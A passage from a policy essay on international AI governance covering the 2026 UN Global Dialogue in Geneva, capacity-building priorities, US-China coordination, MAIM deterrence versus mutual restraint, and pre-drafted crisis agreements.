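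### What did countries ask for in Geneva?

Countries without frontier developers had their best opportunity to shape the agenda at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the meeting was the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence global AI governance.

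Six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. Even if every UN member had sent a submission, governments would have sent less than 13% of the total.

The questionnaire asked respondents to choose up to four themes for urgent action. The OECD (2026) reproduces the question in its answer, and Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the full list of seven:

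- safety, including security and trust
- capacity-building
- the effects of AI on society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, along with technical questions
- ways to make different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- openness about AI systems, responsibility for them and human oversight
- open software, data and models

Respondents ticked themes without ranking them, so the rankings presumably show how many members of each group ticked each theme. This may make the split between governments and everyone else look sharper than it is. For example, if 90 out of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 85 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though at least 75 governments ticked both.

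The question also asked about priorities for action and engagement "by your entity", so the answers partly reflect what each respondent works on or can act on. A government with no AI companies might tick capacity-building because it can act there, even if it worries more about an AI-designed pandemic. A research group that studies safety would naturally tick safety.

Respondents can also tick the same goal and disagree about what it means. The CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, ticked both safety and capacity-building. It also warned against overly prescriptive regulation and wanted the chair's summary to collect examples of successful AI adoption. A human rights group could easily have ticked safety because it wanted stricter regulation. For capacity-building, GSA (2026) asked for effective financing and suggested building on an existing proposal for a Global Fund on AI, with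 a way to track the money and a roadmap for national projects. Many governments might object to paying for this, even though few companies would object to capacity-building as a goal.

The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found emerging agreement that countries need capacity and "not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. For example, a country whose doctors can use a foreign diagnostic model has access, but to have capacity it also needs its own experts who can test the model on local patients, adapt it and decide when doctors shouldn't rely on it.

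If governments put capacity first, money for computing power and training could spread powerful AI before the recipients can secure it. But a country that cannot test models has to rely on foreign assurances of safety, which may be based on tests in English. Governments can reduce the security risk by paying for evaluators and security staff as well as computers.

### Do the three goals leave development out?

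Some of what these governments want already belongs to the three goals, and some does not:

| Project | Goal it serves |
|---|---|
| Training officials to test models in local languages | Shared understanding |
| Helping a ministry secure its models and chips | Managed proliferation |
| Setting up a national emergency team for cyberattacks | Limiting and responding to harms |
| Building a computing centre for local companies | None directly, and it may spread powerful AI |
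| Connecting rural schools and clinics to the internet | None |

The last two projects could matter most to a poor country. The AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped to launch in July 2026, has made closing the digital divide for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline a priority. Even if states fully achieved all three goals, those people could be safe from AI-assisted attacks and still get nothing from AI. The three goals therefore leave out development, which a government can reasonably seek as an end in itself.

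Not every AI agreement needs a development chapter. A hotline between two nuclear powers works just as well without one. But wealthy states that want nearly universal support for something like incident reporting should expect to pay for some development projects too. The recipients will want help that continues after the donor has got what it wanted.

### Small steps or binding limits?

Many researchers who study US-China relations would start with steps that need little trust. Brookings wants regular exchanges between the two governments' technical experts, and would add red lines and limits on releases only once a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues for competing with China while making narrow deals on shared dangers, because China will develop advanced AI even if it stays behind the United States.

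Supporters of small steps think governments have to work for cooperation. In a paper on the incentives that AGI would create, RAND researchers conclude that cooperation will take a deliberate diplomatic effort, which the United States and China should begin right away. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 follows this approach. So do the first items on a list of five results that the Center for American Progress hoped for. The first is a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The second, which is more ambitious, is for the two governments to define in advance what kind of security threat should lead them to slow development. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't commit either government to slow down today, but it would make a later refusal harder to defend.

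Coordination that begins with small steps can stall after the first one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes part of the problem to the agencies that have to follow up a summit. If they cannot evaluate models, define thresholds and coordinate security with economic interests, approval from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". American administrations also replace many senior officials every four years, so the people who built a relationship may leave before it is useful. Brookings' proposal partly addresses these problems, because specialists who meet often can keep a process going between summits. It cannot help an agency that has no specialists, which is a reason to hire them before seeking a more ambitious agreement.

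Those who want binding limits first think this gradual approach misjudges the time available, because building trust may take ten years of meetings and dangerous AI may arrive sooner. MIRI's proposal for a halt and the conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues differ greatly in strictness, but both would have states agree on limits before anyone builds the most dangerous models. One objection is that the American government rejects global rules and no one can yet verify strict limits. Supporters can reply that political positions sometimes change quickly and that verification will not improve unless governments fund it now.

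Governments can begin work before they settle this argument. IFP wants the United States and China to prepare verification measures alongside their joint guidelines, and countries with AI institutes to do similar work together. Officials who doubt that limits will ever be necessary can support this as technical cooperation, while those who want limits soon can support it as preparation for them.

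### Deterrence or mutual restraint?

Other researchers start from the danger that one state's bid for superintelligence could provoke a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, stay competitive, and deter each other from seizing a "strategic monopoly".

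Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the third and best-known part mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state races towards dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in an extreme case, by physically attacking data centres. A state that expects this response has no reason to start the race. They compare the result to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. MAIM's main attraction is that it needs neither a treaty nor trust.

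Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, that there is no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified, and that a state expecting an attack might hurry to get superintelligence first. He also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. Under MAIM each side threatens to strike first, whereas in the Cold War neither side gained by striking first because the other could still strike back.

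An example with invented numbers shows how much MAIM demands of intelligence agencies. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Spies would notice a real breakthrough 80% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 20% of the time when there was none. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%.

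Roughly five out of six alarms would be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a country that had done nothing unusual. If the false alarm rate were only 1%, about 81% of alarms would be real. More openness between rivals would therefore help this kind of deterrence work, but the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to hide their data centres.

Supporters of MAIM can answer that much sabotage would be secret and limited, so it would not need hundreds of missiles. They also present MAIM partly as a prediction that states facing a rival's monopoly will try to stop it whatever researchers advise. If so, an alternative has to change what governments fear as well as show that attacks are unwise.

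Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, tries to do that in four ways. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would improve their intelligence about each other's programmes and about accidents and misuse. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would also make its AI infrastructure and the rest of society harder to damage, for example by dispersing and defending data centres and protecting power grids. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for the promises to work alone, so he centres the plan on resilience, which still works if the other side breaks its promises.

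The plan depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no one will gain total dominance at a single moment. Mazarr concedes that leaders could behave very differently if one profound threshold did appear. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies less on such a forecast. Under its strategy, the United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

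These plans are better than MAIM for avoiding a war because they give neither side a reason to strike early. They do much less to make AI reliable. A developer could still lose control of its own model even if its country had well-defended data centres and a firm promise from its rival. Countries therefore need rules for developers as well as mutual restraint.

### Agreements prepared for a crisis

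If strict agreements are impossible today, governments could draft them now and sign them when a crisis changes their minds. Chatham House recommends preparing such "off-the-shelf" agreements. It says states first need to settle the purpose, main obligations, wording and general approach to enforcement. They then need to divide the draft into modules, so that they can use the parts that suit a particular crisis and amend them later. They also need to make sure that existing bodies are ready to monitor and enforce whatever they adopt.

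A draft helps because the political will to act may not last. Suppose that for six months after a serious incident, governments are willing to accept limits. They would miss this opportunity if they needed 18 months to negotiate from nothing, but not if a finished draft cut the negotiations to four months.

Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries are phasing down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The text was ready years before governments agreed on the policy. But no sudden disaster led to that agreement, so the case is better evidence for the value of having a draft ready than for what happens in a crisis. Chernobyl may be a closer precedent. In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that cross borders. After the explosion in April 1986, governments used them as a basis for the early notification convention, which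 they adopted within five months.

A RAND paper outlined in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) applies similar thinking to the United States and China. It assumes that the United States benefits from keeping its options for working with China open, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. This requires less of today's politicians than a treaty does, since an official can prepare for cooperation without endorsing it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues more generally that some ideas that look infeasible or unnecessary now will seem obvious in hindsight.

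Exercises also support early preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of simulated crises called the Robot Insurgency scenario. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The exercises show what experienced people think they would lack, but they can't test whether a real rival would cooperate.

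Waiting for a crisis has two problems. The crisis may not fit any prepared draft, though modular drafts can partly solve this. It may also be so severe that an agreement comes too late. A government that takes the second possibility seriously should treat prepared agreements as insurance while it works on prevention.

### Does shared understanding have to come first?

The proposals differ most in where they put binding limits and in what has to go right:

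| Approach | First step | Binding limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Regular exchanges between experts | Later, once trust has grown | Enough time |
| Limits first | A treaty on the most dangerous development | At once or in planned stages | Political will and verification |
| Deterrence | Threats to sabotage a bid for dominance | None by treaty | Accurate intelligence and credible threats |
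| Mutual restraint | Promises not to attack, with stronger defences | None on the pace of AI | Gradual progress in AI |
| Crisis preparation | Draft agreements and response plans | When a crisis creates support | A crisis that states survive and the drafts fit |

China Focus argues that joint research gives governments the common knowledge that policy coordination depends on. It also describes the two governments as further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade. If all coordination required shared understanding first, incident response would have to wait until the two governments moved closer together.

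Two governments can warn each other of AI incidents without first reaching a scientific consensus. They need only a few shared definitions and a rough idea of what counts as serious. Even if they disagree about whether AI might one day destroy humanity, both can want to know that a model is attacking a hospital by mistake. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel but still agreed with China to set up an incident channel. That channel is still unproven, but the obstacles are a lack of thresholds and staff, which a scientific consensus would not provide.

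Governments can respond to an incident together before they share an understanding of the risks, and the response can help produce that understanding. If two governments examine the same incident, they get common evidence of how a real system failed, which may persuade a doubtful official more than a test score. This works best with minor incidents, when neither side has much to hide.

Limits on development depend on each rival knowing that the other accepts the evidence of danger. Verification tools take years to build, and states can develop them before reaching an agreement because nobody has to use them until then.

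Some researchers reject a strict order. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between competing states to establish that way of living. They think each depends on the other, so a government that finished one before starting the other might achieve neither. A sensible programme would start work on resilience, incident warnings and verification research together, and delay burdensome limits until rivals can verify each other's compliance.

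### Should everyone be at the table?

A small group can act faster, but the best group depends on the task. To reach a shared understanding, states need a few skilled institutes to run tests and a much larger forum to consider the results. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) argued ahead of the Geneva meeting that the dialogue should reflect the people AI governs as well as those who build it. It also called for the process to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap. A universal forum is also the natural place to discuss capacity-building, since most small groups don't include the countries that need help.

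Chatham House finds universal forums useful for agreeing on common language and red lines before an emergency, but too slow to respond to one. It would begin with rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries, which already trust each other and share intelligence. That is probably the quickest way to start, but the teams would have no authority over a Chinese developer or cloud company. They would need a working channel to the Chinese government, and they would have to let other countries ask for help, because attackers may well choose places with weak defences.

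Limits on AI development depend above all on the United States and China, but neither Pax Silica nor the World AI Cooperation Organization brings them together. Several participants in the discussion worried that the rival projects would divide AI governance into two camps.

The UN is unlikely to settle such limits soon. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, and the scientific panel has a three-year term. One speaker in the discussion said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor, without creating new ones. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.
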